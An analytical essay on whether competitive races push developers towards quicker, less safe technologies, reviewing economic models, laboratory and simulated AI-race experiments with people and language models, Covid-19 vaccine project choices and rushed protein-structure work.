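The right-hand side is the effect of competition on a firm's choice, apart from the effect of how easy each project is. It is zero for a lone firm and grows with each rival. A firm that switches to the treatment is more likely to finish a project soon. If it succeeds, the vaccine loses half its value, but most of that loss falls on rivals who might have finished the vaccine first, and the firm ignores their share.

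To put numbers on this, suppose a lone firm would need an average of ten years for the vaccine and five for the treatment, and the discount rate is 5%. The formulas then give:

| Firms | Advantage of starting with the vaccine (*D*) | What the race adds | Will every firm stay with the vaccine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.40 | No |
| 10 | 0.37 | 1.80 | No |

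The vaccine is the efficient choice in every row, and its advantage grows as firms join, because with many firms at work both products will arrive soon either way. But the incentive to switch grows faster, and it outweighs that advantage once there are three firms.

Anything that makes a whole field more lucrative therefore tends to worsen the distortion, because it attracts more firms. Bryan and colleagues estimate that racing kept some firms away from vaccines early in the Covid-19 pandemic. They also note that a large non-profit that starts work on the hard project may push commercial firms towards quicker ones, because those firms then have less chance of finishing the hard project first. An AI laboratory founded to build a safer design might have the same effect on its competitors.

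This is the clearest theoretical support for the substantive reading, but it depends on the easy project having the higher λ*v*, which is roughly the reward a firm can expect per year of work. Racing favours whichever project has the higher λ*v*, and sometimes that is the harder one. Bryan and colleagues assume it is the easy one. In the numerical example, the treatment offers 6/5 = 1.2 a year and the vaccine 10/10 = 1. If the vaccine were worth more than 12, it would offer more per year than the treatment, and having rivals would strengthen the case for working on it.

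### How unequal the prize has to be

In the earlier invented example, a rival was already building the easier design, and whether the developer copied it depended on how unequal the prizes were. In the next example, also with invented numbers, both firms choose which design to build.

Two firms each choose an easy project worth 6 or a hard one worth 8, and the race ends when either firm finishes. Finishing times are exponential, so a firm's chance of finishing in the next month doesn't depend on how long it has been working. The easy project has three times the finishing rate of the hard one, so a firm working on the easy project beats a firm working on the hard one with probability 3/4. The winner keeps a share *w* of its project's value, and the loser gets the rest.

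If both choose the hard project, each wins half the time and expects 4, whatever *w* is. If one of them switches to the easy project, it expects

¾ × 6*w* + ¼ × 8(1 − *w*) = 2 + 2.5*w*

which is more than 4 only if *w* is above 0.8. If both choose the easy project, each expects 3. A firm that moves from there to the hard project expects 4.5 − 2.5*w*, so neither has a reason to move if *w* is at least 0.6. The table gives one firm's expected payoff at three values of *w*.

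| Winner's share | Rival on hard: choose hard | Rival on hard: choose easy | Rival on easy: choose hard | Rival on easy: choose easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3 |
| 70% | 4 | 3.75 | 2.75 | 3 |
| 100% | 4 | 4.5 | 2 | 3 |

When the winner's share is below 60%, both firms choose the hard project. When it is above 80%, both choose the easy one and each expects a payoff of 3, although each would expect 4 if both chose the hard one.

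Between 60% and 80%, either outcome can last. A firm will stay with the hard project if it expects its rival to, so a credible announcement or a visit to the rival's laboratory might be enough to keep both firms on it. Above 80%, such reassurance doesn't help, because a firm gains by switching even if it is certain its rival won't.

A lone firm that didn't mind waiting would choose the hard project, since 8 is more than 6. With a 5% discount rate, it would still choose it if it expected the hard project to take less than 12 years. In those cases, only rivalry would make a firm switch to the easy project.

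But a winner-take-all prize doesn't guarantee that firms will switch to the easy project. If the easy project were less than twice as quick as the hard one, neither firm would gain by being the first to leave the hard project. Harris's argument therefore holds only if the easier option is much easier or the two options are worth nearly the same.

### Why patents and prizes may not help

Raising the reward for every invention does not correct firms' choice between projects. If both projects in the two-firm example were worth twice as much, the thresholds would still be 60% and 80%, because each firm compares one project with the other. In a field that new firms can enter, the larger rewards would also attract more competitors, which would strengthen the incentive to choose quick projects. Bryan and colleagues point out that patent buyouts have this problem. In a buyout, a government buys the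 patent on an invention so that everyone can use it cheaply. This may be good for consumers, but it also makes inventing more profitable.

Bryan and Lemus argue that an effective policy must account for inventions that firms could have made but didn't. A patent office that receives an application for a new treatment can check whether the treatment is original, but not whether the firm should have been working on a vaccine. In an earlier abstract of their paper, reproduced on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, they warn that common policies such as patents and prizes may do worse than leaving the market alone.

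A reward aimed only at the hard project works better. Suppose the winner takes everything in the two-firm example. If both firms are on the hard project, raising its value from 8 to just over 9 is enough to keep them there. If both have already moved to the easy project, the hard project's value has to rise above 12 before either will return, because a firm that returns alone has only a one in four chance of winning. Preventing the switch therefore takes a much smaller increase than reversing it. But whoever sets the reward has to know roughly how difficult and how valuable both projects are.

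Bryan and colleagues recommend three policies of this selective kind:

- subsidies that go only to difficult, valuable projects
- permission for rivals to work together on those projects, which removes the reason to race
- a promise to pay what the hard invention was originally worth, even if an easier substitute arrives first.

These models assume that people often know in advance which inventions would be valuable. That is reasonable for a vaccine in a pandemic, but less so for AI, where researchers disagree about which designs would be safer and how long each would take to build.

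### Crowding into the most rewarding problems

Competition can also draw too many researchers into valuable problems, including hard ones. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) models a fixed number of researchers who choose among many unsolved problems. Each extra researcher on a problem adds less than the one before, because researchers on the same problem duplicate some of each other's work. But a newcomer still gets an equal chance of the reward, partly at the expense of the people already there. As a result, too many researchers work on the problems with the highest returns and too few on the others.

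Their smallest example has two researchers, two periods, and problems worth 3 and 1. In each period, a researcher working alone on a problem solves it with probability 3/8, and two working together solve it with probability 1/2. Their expected total is 2.50 if both start on the more valuable problem and about 2.55 if they start on separate ones. But if one starts on the more valuable problem, the other expects 1.25 from joining and only about 0.90 from taking the less valuable one, so both start on the more valuable problem.

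Spreading researchers across problems is better partly because a valuable problem that nobody solves today can still be solved later. A planner who cares about total value can wait, but a competing researcher who waits may find that somebody else has solved it first. Hopenhayn and Squintani conclude that markets solve valuable problems too soon.

This result only partly conflicts with Bryan and Lemus's, in which firms neglect a valuable project because it is hard. Hopenhayn and Squintani rank problems by expected return for a given amount of research, so a problem can rank highly because it is easy. If all the problems are worth the same, too many researchers choose the easiest ones. Hopenhayn and Squintani also mention later work by Lee, who found in a two-project model that a more valuable innovation may attract too few researchers if it is harder.

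Some of the difference comes from the models' assumptions about extra effort. Hopenhayn and Squintani explain that researchers in Bryan and Lemus's framework can switch projects freely and don't duplicate each other's work. It is then efficient for everybody to work on the best project at once. Large AI companies probably do duplicate a lot of work, since they keep many of their methods secret.

Crowding can cause large losses. In one version of the model, where researchers can't move to a new problem after finishing one, the best allocation produces up to about 20% more value than the competitive one. Hopenhayn and Squintani think the losses can be far larger when researchers can move. They argue that patents don't prevent this waste because a patent covers a solution, and the waste arises because nobody owns the unsolved problem. They suggest subsidising research that is less profitable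 or less likely to succeed.

If advanced general-purpose AI is the most rewarding problem available, their model suggests that companies will reach it too early, even if it is very hard, and that less profitable work such as safety research will get too few people. That would be a reason to worry about racing even if Harris were wrong that easier designs come first.

### When competition favours harder projects

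The cost of releasing inventions can push firms towards harder projects. *Research Races* (Llambias and Murphy, 2026) models two firms that choose between incremental innovations, which need one breakthrough each, and a radical innovation, which needs two. A firm can release the first half of the radical innovation separately or wait and release the whole. Each release has a fixed cost, such as a patent fee or a clinical trial.

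Suppose an incremental innovation is worth 3 and a complete radical one is worth 5. Two breakthroughs can produce either two incremental innovations, worth 6 minus two release costs, or one radical innovation, worth 5 minus one release cost. Leaving aside delays and rivals, incremental work yields more if a release costs less than 1, and radical work does if it costs more.

Higher costs also discourage firms from releasing the first half early. Early release lets a firm claim part of the reward before its rival does, but gives the rival the knowledge to start on the second half. The firm may then abandon the project if the second half isn't worth much by itself, so a high release cost makes it more likely to keep going.

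But higher costs make all innovation less profitable, so firms invest less. Llambias and Murphy find that low fees are best when the radical innovation is valuable enough, because firms will pursue it anyway. Research subsidies also favour radical projects and don't reduce investment, but they cost public money.

A compulsory safety test for each new AI model would be a release cost of this kind. It might lead companies to release fewer, larger updates and spend longer on each. It wouldn't necessarily make them choose safer designs, since a radical innovation can be more dangerous than an incremental one. The best policy in the model also leads firms to complete the radical innovation soonest, which someone worried about superintelligence would not want.

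Competition can encourage ambitious projects even without a charge. Bryan and Williams (2021) observe in *Innovation: Market Failures and Public Policies* that only research with very uncertain results can win a winner-take-all contest. Suppose a conventional design always scores 5, while a risky one scores 10 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. The highest score wins, with ties broken at random. Against one conventional rival, the conventional design is the better choice because it wins half the time. Against nine, the risky design is better because it still wins a fifth of the time, while the conventional one wins only a tenth.

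A risky project can help when the best result wins, however long it takes. In a contest to finish first, it helps only if it has some chance of finishing unusually early. AI companies compete on both speed and quality, so some may pursue a quick design while others, especially those that are behind, bet on a difficult one. Bryan and Williams also describe Gross's study of logo-design contests, which found the most creative work at intermediate levels of competition. Designers with a high chance of winning produced conventional logos, and designers put in less effort when the expected reward was low.

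### How far this applies to AI

Racing can change which AI a developer builds only if the safer design is worth enough extra that the developer would wait for it if there were no rivals. Take the earlier choice between a design that engineers can inspect and one that will be ready a year sooner. If customers will pay the same for either, even a developer without rivals will probably build the quicker one. The problem then is that the developer doesn't pay for the damage the extra danger may cause. Acemoglu's *Distorted Innovation*, a paper based on a 2023 lecture, treats harms and benefits to outsiders as one reason markets develop the wrong technologies. Bryan and colleagues rule out such effects by assuming that a firm's reward equals the full social value of its invention. Slowing the race would not solve this problem, but making developers liable for the damage might.

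Unlike the Armstrong model, none of these models includes a catastrophe that harms everyone. Adding one to the two-firm example makes the easy project less attractive. Suppose the winner takes everything, and the easy project has a probability *d* of causing a disaster that leaves both firms with nothing. The first firm to switch to the easy project then expects 4.5(1 − *d*), so it gains by switching only if *d* is below about 11%. If both firms are on the easy project, they will stay there unless *d* is above about 33%.

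A firm gains less safety if it abandons the easy project alone, because its rival may still finish and cause the disaster. If *d* is 20%, the chance of disaster is 20% if both firms pursue the easy project and 15% if only one does. This makes agreement between the firms more valuable. Their beliefs about the danger also matter, since a firm that puts it at 5% will switch to the easy project even if the true figure is 30%.

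The models are also a poor guide to what a rich developer would do, since it can run several projects at once. Firms in Bryan and colleagues' model can split their effort, but they gain nothing by it because doubling the effort on a project doubles the rate at which they finish it. In practice, the thousandth engineer on a project probably adds less than the hundredth, so a large company has a reason to start a second project. *The road not taken* (2016) models firms that each choose a set of projects. For such firms, racing might change how many people and computers each project gets.

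Most of these models assume that developers know how difficult each project is. AI developers have to guess, and a discovery could make the harder design the quicker one to build. Racing may slow the spread of such discoveries. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models firms that divide their resources between developing a product directly and researching a new technology that would speed up development. It finds that very large rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing what they learn, which slows innovation overall. A company that found a faster way to build a safer system might therefore keep it secret while its rivals went on building the less safe one.

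In Bryan and colleagues' model, firms eventually complete both projects, so starting with the wrong one mainly causes delay. For example, people can take a treatment for a few years and then get the vaccine. If the first advanced AI gave its owner a decisive advantage or caused a catastrophe, there might be no chance to build the second. The wrong order would then do much more harm, but that alone would not make developers more likely to choose it.

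## Experiments with people and AI models in simulated races

Experimenters can check the models' predictions by watching what people do when real money is at stake. Most of these experiments measure how much risk people take, so they provide more evidence about caution than about the choice of technology.

### Paying only the winner

Eriksen and Kvaløy (2012), in *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments*, compared 120 Norwegian students who competed for a prize with 160 who did not. In each of nine rounds, every student received 100 units of experimental money and chose how much to bet. A bet had a two-in-three chance of losing and a one-in-three chance of winning two and a half times the stake, so betting made money on average. Students who did not compete kept what they earned. The others played in groups of three, and only the one with the most money at the end won 600 kroner (about $108 at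 the time). The table gives the average bet.

| When students saw results | Paid for their own results | Only the winner paid |
|---|---|---|
| After every round | 49 | 60 |
| After every third round | 59 | 55 |

Students who saw results after every round bet about a fifth more when they were competing. When results came less often, the competitors bet slightly less, but that difference could easily be chance. AI companies are probably more like the first group, because they often see what their rivals have released.

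The evidence for that increase is weaker than it looks. The statistical test treats nine bets by one student as nine separate pieces of evidence, although a bold student may bet heavily every time. The journal version, *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments* (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2014), is also more cautious about the effect of feedback. It describes only a tendency for competitors to take more risk when they see results more often.

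That experiment compared a winner-take-all prize with no contest, while *Grind or Gamble?* (Andersson, Holm and Wengström, 2019) compared different ways of dividing the prizes within a contest. Participants could pay to improve their expected result or to make it more variable. When the winner took everything, they spent heavily on variability. A scheme with three levels of prize gave the experimenters some control over both kinds of spending, though participants were slow to change their habits.

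This supports the idea behind the windfall clause, that people gamble less when the prize is shared more evenly. But a company that bets on a difficult new design also makes its results less predictable, so a wider spread of results doesn't necessarily mean more danger.

People may also take risks that don't help them win. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, ran tournaments in which the best strategy was to take no risk. In the most competitive version, fewer than 10% of participants followed it in the first rounds, and most of the others took more risk as the game went on. Participants took less risk when they had fewer competitors, or when they no longer saw what each round's winner had done. If executives make the same mistake, a race could be more dangerous than predicted by models that assume perfectly rational players, though executives have far more time and advice than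 students in a laboratory.

### Ahead and behind

Position in the contest also matters. In the tournament with results after every round, Eriksen and Kvaløy found that leaders bet 47 units on average and students who were behind bet 68. This makes sense when second place pays nothing, because a student who is behind has little to lose by betting more.

A leader's best response depends on whether the competitors' gambles tend to succeed together. Suppose a leader is one point ahead, and each player can either add two points for certain or gamble on an even chance of four points or none. If the laggard gambles and the leader does not, the laggard wins half the time. If both gamble and their results are independent, the laggard wins only a quarter of the time. If the two gambles always succeed or fail together, the leader can guarantee a win by copying the laggard.

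Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, tested a two-player contest in which each player chose between a risky and a safe strategy. In their theory, this choice depends on how closely the risky outcomes are correlated and on the size of the lead, and participants mostly behaved as predicted. When AI companies rely on similar methods, their gambles may mostly succeed or fail together. A leader would then have a strong reason to copy a rival's risky method, even one it would not have chosen alone.

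Experiments on patent races measure investment instead of risk, and their results are less clear. Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2002) tested a 1987 model by the economists Christopher Harris and John Vickers. Tied competitors invested more as they neared the end, but leaders did not invest more than followers who were only slightly behind. The race also did not come close to a monopoly as the gap widened. Zizzo concluded that the evidence gave the theory only limited support.

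In a newer experiment, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, players tried hardest when they were tied, less hard when they led, and least when they were behind. This is compatible with the betting results, since a player who is behind may invest less in steady progress and still be more willing to gamble. For AI, it suggests that a developer far behind its rivals might do less research while taking more chances with what it releases.

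### People in a simulated AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a game based on Han and colleagues' evolutionary model. Participants were paired online, and each played a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. Choosing Safe moved a player forward one step, while choosing Unsafe moved them one and a half steps.

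Unsafe also paid more immediately: 2.4 units rather than 1 against a Safe rival, and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe rival. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

A winner who had chosen Unsafe, but not a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. At the 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

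Suppose each player makes the same choice in every round. Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas then give a player these expected earnings over a race of average length, nine rounds:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Only this player Unsafe | Only this player Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At the two higher levels, a pair does much better if both stay Safe. But a player can beat an always-Safe rival with a single Unsafe choice. In a nine-round race at the 90% maximum, that choice brings a 10% risk of a setback and raises the player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99.

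Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general willingness to gamble, measured by a choice among six bets before the race, to predict their choices. Neither prediction held. After the first round, participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both risk levels, and their choice of bet did not predict their choices in the race. The design may partly explain the similar rates, because one Unsafe choice in a nine-round race adds about 7 percentage points of risk at the 60% maximum and 10 at the 90% maximum.

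Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than the other two groups. However, 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The differences between the groups are no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and willingness to gamble, so it is uncertain whether the lower risk made people less careful.

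### How firm the exploratory findings are

The results did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's predictions, so they looked for other patterns in how the races unfolded. The main regressions use 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. In the table, a positive coefficient means that Unsafe was more likely. The *p*-value is the probability of a pattern at least this strong if there were no real connection. Researchers usually call a result significant if its *p*-value is below 0.05. The last column comes from a different kind of regression, which Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance to test willingness to gamble.

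| Predictor of an Unsafe choice | Main regression | Without the first-round choice | Planned regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival chose Unsafe last round | 0.607 (*p* = 0.002) | 0.640 (*p* = 0.001) | 0.282 (*p* = 0.057) |
| Being one step further ahead | −0.296 (*p* = 0.048) | −0.238 (*p* = 0.113) | −0.286 (*p* = 0.064) |
| Player chose Unsafe last round | −0.193 (not significant) | −0.173 (not significant) | −0.620 (*p* < 0.001) |
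| Player chose Unsafe in round one | 0.217 (*p* between 0.05 and 0.1) | – | – |

The response to a rival's Unsafe move is the best supported of these findings. If a player would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, a coefficient of 0.607 raises that to about 65%, or between 56% and 73% allowing for sampling error. In the planned regression, the rate rises only to 57%, and the increase just misses statistical significance. That estimate could be too low, because the regression gives each pair its own general tendency towards Unsafe play, which may absorb part of a response that lasts the whole race.

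The evidence about position is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. The coefficient of −0.296 is barely significant, and it applies only when both players have just chosen Safe. For a player who has just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the regression's other terms bring the coefficient to about +0.17, so being further ahead is associated with slightly more Unsafe play. In simpler regressions that use one coefficient for all situations, the coefficient is also positive but not significant.

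The rules give another reason why a player who is behind might choose Unsafe. Losers can't suffer a setback, and Unsafe pays 1.4 units more per round whatever the rival does. Somebody who has given up on winning should therefore choose Unsafe every time for the extra pay. The experiment can't distinguish this motive from fear of falling behind.

Fernández Domingos and Han also suggest that choosing Unsafe early makes people more likely to keep choosing it. People who started with Unsafe chose it somewhat more often later, but that link is only marginally significant once the regression accounts for the rest of the race. In the planned regression, players who had just chosen Unsafe were less likely to choose it again immediately.

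None of these patterns proves cause and effect. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that a rival's last move may have been a reply to something the player did earlier. An experimenter could isolate the effect of the rival's move by matching people with a computer opponent that chooses Unsafe at random times.

The experiment also doesn't show that competition made people less careful, because every participant had a rival. Every race had the same prize, so we can't tell whether people would have chosen Safe more often if the loser had received a share. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure. That may be sensible, but it's based more on the theory than on anything they varied in the experiment.

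A setback took money only from the player who had taken the risk, whereas a catastrophe of the kind Armstrong and colleagues modelled would hurt everyone. People might be more careful if their choices could also ruin somebody else, or less careful if they expected the other player to ruin them anyway.

### AI models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven AI language models: OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, three of Google's Gemini Flash models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The OpenAI and Google models are smaller and cheaper than those companies' best models, so the results may not hold for the most capable systems.

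The models differed widely in how often they chose Unsafe. Over the first five rounds, people chose it 56% of the time, GPT-5-nano 17%, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33%, GPT-5.4-nano 54%, and the Gemini models between 73% and 83%. The next table shows how five of the models responded to the maximum risk, with ten races for each model at each level. The figures for people exclude the first round.

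| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply to the level of risk, choosing Unsafe on almost every decision at the lowest risk and on almost none at the highest. This is close to what would earn a pair the most, since two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones at 10% risk and far less at 90%. But the models played against copies of themselves, which probably makes it easier to settle on the same choice. A cautious model might behave quite differently against a reckless one.

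GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but apparently for different reasons, judging from the choices. Pham and colleagues used the state of the race to predict each player's next move. A rival's last move was the best predictor for people and for Claude Sonnet 5, but no single predictor stood out for GPT-5.4-nano. Even for people, the predictions had a balanced accuracy of only 54%, compared with 50% for guessing, so most of what people did remains unexplained.

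Pham and colleagues also reran the original regression on the human data and got almost the same coefficients. This makes a calculation error unlikely, but it isn't a new test of the findings, because the data came from the same participants. Fernández Domingos and Han also co-wrote the paper.

Small changes to the instructions had large effects. When Pham and colleagues told models that they were playing an executive with a high rather than a low tolerance for risk, Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Researchers who simulate an AI race with language models could therefore make it cautious or reckless by changing how they describe the players.

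Some of the models may not have understood the game either. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. In another test, it never chose Unsafe when the game was about technology, but did so up to about a third of the time when the same rules came with a different story. Larger and newer models may well do better, so these failures don't invalidate the other results. But they show that sensible-looking choices don't prove that a model is reasoning about the race.

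The two OpenAI models also played races with more competitors. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 84% and 87% of the time. Neither pattern supports a simple rule that models choose Unsafe more often when they have more rivals. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so Pham and colleagues don't attribute the differences to the number of rivals.

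With no character described in its instructions, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, choosing Unsafe in 33% of decisions when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. When the instructions described a risk-loving executive, it chose Unsafe less often when it was last (50%) than when it was leading or tied (63%). Pham and colleagues suspect the pattern reversed because Unsafe choices move players forward, so the most reckless players tend to end up in the lead. The same problem affects any study that compares leaders and laggards without assigning their positions at random.

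These results are useful evidence of how AI models might act if allowed to make competitive decisions, but poor evidence of how executives or governments would act. The models didn't even reproduce the variety of choices that people made when playing for a few pounds.

### Strategy games

Some researchers study AI races through strategy games in which people play rival developers or governments. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues discuss this approach in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025). A long game can include negotiation, espionage and sudden political crises, which a 20-minute experiment leaves out, so it can suggest moves not included in the mathematical models.

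Such games are weak evidence about how often real races would end badly. Somebody has to decide how likely a catastrophe is after each move, either by writing a rule in advance or by judging during play. If a facilitator thinks rushed AI is very dangerous, more games will end in disaster, even if the players behave the same way. People who volunteer for a game about AI races may also arrive expecting a race, and they lose nothing if their country in the game is destroyed.

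Comparing games would be more informative than counting disasters. A researcher could run the same scenario many times, assign players to teams at random, and tell only half the groups that a rival was close. Each session would count as one result, however many people played in it, because the players influence each other.

### A choice between technologies

None of these experiments tests a choice between an easy technology and a hard one. Unsafe development is quicker in Fernández Domingos and Han's game, but choosing it differs from choosing an easier technology. Players could switch in any round and keep all their progress, while a company that abandons one design for another usually has to redo much of the work, so its first choice matters more. The Safe option also led to the same prize as the Unsafe one, whereas the substantive reading of the easiest-first claim requires a harder option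 that is worth waiting for.

An experimenter could test that interpretation with the two-firm example from the economic models, in which the easy project is quicker to finish but worth less than the hard one. Some participants would work alone, with enough time to finish either project. Others would race a rival, and the experimenter would vary the winner's share of the value.

Many participants in *No guts, no glory* took risks that did not help them win, so people with rivals might well switch to the easy project before the winner's share reaches the predicted 80%. Adding a risk of disaster to the easy project would show whether they still switch when the quicker option is also more dangerous.

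## Evidence from earlier technology races

In early 2020, hundreds of drug companies had to choose between looking for a Covid-19 treatment, often by testing an existing drug, and trying to develop a vaccine, which was harder but more valuable. Each company knew that its rivals were making the same choice. Nobody could run an experiment in which some companies had no rivals, but economists can estimate how the companies would have chosen if they had expected less competition.

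### Vaccines and treatments for Covid-19

Bryan and colleagues applied their theory of project choice to this episode. They used a commercial database that records when each drug project began, who ran it and what kind of drug it involved. By June 2020 it contained 347 usable Covid-19 projects, 81 of them vaccines. They ended their sample there because governments began offering large subsidies for vaccines in late May, which would have hidden any effect of competition.

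Vaccines made up a smaller share of companies' new COVID-19 projects as the field became more crowded. They accounted for 46% of the projects begun before 11 March 2020, when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, and 19% of those begun afterwards. Companies began vaccine projects about two and a half times as often after that date as before it, but they began other projects about nine times as often.

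Many of the latecomers had never worked on vaccines, which explains part of the shift. But among firms that had already worked on both a vaccine and a drug for an infectious disease, the share choosing a vaccine also fell, from 76% to 51%. That comparison covers only 80 projects, and the difference is marginally significant once the regression controls for the firms' age and size.

These figures don't show that rivals caused the shift. The firms best placed to make a vaccine may have started early, and by March hospitals urgently needed treatments. Bryan and colleagues therefore built a structural model, which uses firms' choices to estimate how much each project was worth to them and then simulates what they would have done under other conditions. In the model, firms arrive one at a time, see how many rivals are on each project and estimate how many are still to come. Each then commits to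 a vaccine or a treatment, and the first success of either kind ends the race. The model's development speeds are based on historical approval times and make a treatment about 37% quicker to develop than a vaccine.

The table gives the number of simulated firms, out of 347, that work on vaccines.

| Scenario | Firms on vaccines |
|---|---|
| Firms earn ordinary profits, as they did | 80.8 |
| Firms earn the full social value of what they invent | 134.3 |
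| Full social value, and later entrants expect few more rivals | 166.2 |
| Full social value, and early entrants expect the later rush | 107.9 |
| A planner assigns firms to do the most good | 140.4 |

The planner puts 74% more firms on vaccines than the market does, a gap of about 60 firms. Most of this gap arises because a firm pays the whole cost of developing a vaccine but earns only part of its value, not because firms are racing. Bryan and colleagues assume that society gains 2.7 times what the inventor does. When the simulated firms receive that full value, the gap shrinks to about six firms.

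Those six firms are the 10.2% that Bryan and colleagues attribute to racing. The figure is a share of the 60 missing firms, not a 10.2% drop in vaccine projects. Six firms are only about 4% of the number the planner wants. The result also depends heavily on the assumed multiple of 2.7. If society gained no more than the inventor did, the total gap would be less than one firm.

Firms' expectations about rivals have a larger effect on their choices. In the simulations, the number of firms working on vaccines ranges from 108 to 166, depending on how much competition they expect. The same firms choose the easier project more often when they expect more rivals, which is good evidence for the substantive reading of the easiest-first claim, at least among drug companies. But switching away from vaccines isn't always a mistake. The highest number, 166, is more than the planner wants because it includes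 inexperienced firms that would find a vaccine very expensive to develop.

The estimates also conflict with the theory's assumption that the easy project offers more reward per year of work. A vaccine was worth an estimated 41 times as much to its inventor as a treatment, although the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 71. The estimate of 41 implies that a vaccine offered roughly 30 times as much per year of work. Firms chose treatments because vaccines would have cost them more to develop, and extra rivals made that cost harder to justify by reducing each firm's chance of winning.

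Bryan and colleagues repeated the analysis for a choice between new drugs and existing drugs that firms could repurpose. Here the planner would have moved 28 more firms to new drugs, and racing accounted for about a third of the gap. A version of the model in which firms ignore their rivals fitted the data worse, with an average squared error 2.6 times as large, so firms probably took their rivals into account.

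Competition may also have kept some people out of Covid-19 research altogether, which the simulations can't capture because they hold the number of firms fixed. *Crises and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2020), an earlier draft of the same study, gives anecdotal evidence that some leading researchers considered working on Covid-19 but were put off by how crowded the field was.

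### Haste in structural biology

Scientists race too, because the first to publish a discovery gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied biologists who work out the shapes of proteins. A team grows crystals of a protein, fires X-rays at them and fits a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. It then deposits the model in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, usually around the time it submits a paper. Spending longer on the crystals or the model tends to improve the result, but it also gives another team more time to publish first.

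This field is unusually good for studying haste because the archive scores each structure by fixed technical standards. The scores measure how fine the X-ray detail is, how well the model fits data that the team set aside, and how many parts of the protein bend at implausible angles. Hill and Stein combined these scores into one index so they could measure the quality of a team's work separately from the importance of the protein.

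Two teams counted as racing if they worked on the same or a nearly identical protein and the slower team had already deposited its structure when the faster team's became public. The archive normally releases every deposit within a year, so a losing team's work becomes public even if the team gives up on publishing it. About 8% of the structures in the main comparison came from such races.

A count of actual races would miss teams that hurry because they fear a rival that doesn't exist. Hill and Stein therefore relied mainly on a protein's potential, expecting proteins with more potential to attract more rivals. They measured potential by predicting how many citations a paper on the structure would receive, using only facts available beforehand, such as how many papers had already discussed the protein.

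They compared proteins near the top of this scale (the 90th percentile) with proteins near the bottom (the 10th). The more promising proteins were about 60% more likely to be the subject of a race. Teams finished them more than two months sooner, and their structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure to about the 24th percentile.

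The evidence for lower quality is stronger than the evidence for greater speed. When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, the difference in quality shrank to about half a standard deviation but remained clear, while the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant. Their timings leave out growing the crystals, often the longest step, so Hill and Stein could easily have missed some of the haste.

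Another possible explanation for the lower quality is that important proteins are harder to solve. Hill and Stein's results changed little when they allowed for the size of each molecule. They also looked at structural-genomics groups, which receive US government money to solve a wide variety of proteins and publish papers on only about a fifth of them. These groups have less reason to race, and the quality of their work fell less as a protein's potential rose. If difficulty were the whole explanation, quality should have fallen as much for these groups as for others.

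Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers from several fields. Those who believed a project was very competitive expected to work faster and run fewer quality checks. Hill and Stein varied the description at random, so the difference in answers was not due to the kind of scientist who chooses competitive topics. The difference in actual behavior could still be larger or smaller.

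These races are far from winner-take-all. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that winners get more attention, but teams beaten to a result are only 2.6% less likely to publish. A moderate reward for coming first therefore seems enough to make people less careful.

Other teams later repaired most of the damage by solving the same proteins again. Redoing a typical structure costs about $120,000, and Hill and Stein estimate the total since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. The repair was still possible because a poor structure doesn't prevent anyone from producing a better one.

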